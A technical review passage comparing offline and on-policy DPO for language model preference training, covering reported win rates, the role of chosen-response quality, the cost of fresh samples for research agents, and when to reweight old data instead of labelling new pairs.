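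In the chat experiment, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three epochs of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%. On-policy DPO had reached only 39.8% after one round, so the advantage came from repeated sampling.

On-policy training is still limited at first by what the initial policy produces. If that policy produces a response once in 100,000 samples, each of the first fresh samples has the same 1-in-100,000 chance of being that response. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about online preference optimization, which can learn only from what the model itself produces.

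Fresh responses may not account for the whole gap. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) attributes part of it to the separate preference model in iterative DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) gives a related explanation, that judging responses can be simpler than generating them, so a simple reward model narrows the search for a good policy.

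Zhang, Zhou and Cai's offline method, DP3O, fits a preference model to the original pairs and uses its predicted probabilities as soft labels for DPO. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the average win rate was 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO. Better labels on the old responses therefore closed half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. Training took 0.92 hours for DPO, 1.55 for DP3O and 2.67 for iterative DPO.

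### Good chosen responses

Offline data differ in quality as well as coverage. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to sort five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different combinations of chosen and rejected responses. When the worst response was always the rejected one, replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the chosen one, varying the quality of the rejected response changed the result by at most 2.9 points.

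A larger quality gap between the two responses also helped, but mainly because pairs with larger gaps tended to have better chosen responses. When the researchers kept the chosen responses the same and widened the gap, the win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

In the same study, replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Replacing 20% brought no further gain.

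Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, but *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives evidence against a strict limit. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained on chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as one trained on much stronger responses, with an average score 0.4 points higher. In another run, training on chosen responses from a small Llama model raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.5 points, even though the Llama model was worse at the task than the model being trained.

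A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues helps to reconcile these findings. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, the DPO optimum is proportional to

π_ref · (chosen probability / rejected probability)^(1/β).

When β = 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its relative probability multiplied by 1,024. The policy can therefore move well beyond the average chosen response, in the direction that separates chosen from rejected. But if a response appears in neither group, the ratio of its frequencies is undefined, and the policy can learn about it only by generalizing from other responses.

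### The case against fresh samples

Fresh samples are slow and expensive to collect when each response involves a long task. When Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with GRPO in *OffSeeker*, fifty steps cost about $350 in web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

An 8-billion-parameter agent trained offline on 33,000 worked examples and 21,000 preference pairs scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese web-research test, slightly above the 25.5 of a 32-billion-parameter agent trained with online reinforcement learning. But another 8-billion-parameter agent trained online scored 31.8, and reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter agent from 28.3 to 44.1. The offline agent's preference pairs also came from its own earlier version, so they were close to on-policy when DPO began.

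Inaccurate labels on new responses can cancel the benefit of generating them. In Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiments, randomly flipping 45% of the original labels reduced iterative DPO's win rate to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO. The preference model had learned little from these noisy labels, and iterative DPO kept using it to label new responses. *CroCo* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop with an outside reward model. Offline DPO improved early and kept its gain, while online DPO stayed near its starting point.

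Even successful online training can have side effects. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, responses grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's length bias. Online DPO on chat alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

The value of on-policy data also depends on the starting model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy data were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama 3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It proposes that a model benefits first from diverse responses and later from high-quality ones, which it can generate itself only once it is good enough.

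### Choosing between samples and weights

Reweighting is a better choice than collecting new pairs when the dataset contains the right responses in the wrong proportions. If the pairs' log ratios are normally distributed with a variance of 1, then 10,000 old pairs are equivalent to about 3,700 fresh ones, and computing the weights is much cheaper than collecting that many labels. At a variance of 4, the old pairs are equivalent to only 183 fresh ones, and labelling a few hundred new pairs is probably easier than controlling the weights.

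Before deciding, a developer can sample a few hundred responses from the current policy and look for similar ones in the data. If an important kind of response is missing, the developer should label those samples first. These labels can also be used to check whether the reward model is accurate enough to label further samples. If it is, sampling new responses every few updates may be enough.

When neither the dataset nor the current policy contains good responses, people or a stronger model must write them. For linear policies, Kim and colleagues propose a systematic way to bring in outside responses, drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover all the relevant features. In theory, two rounds are enough, however poor the initial policy's coverage. They did not test this design on language models, where nobody knows the relevant features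 in advance.
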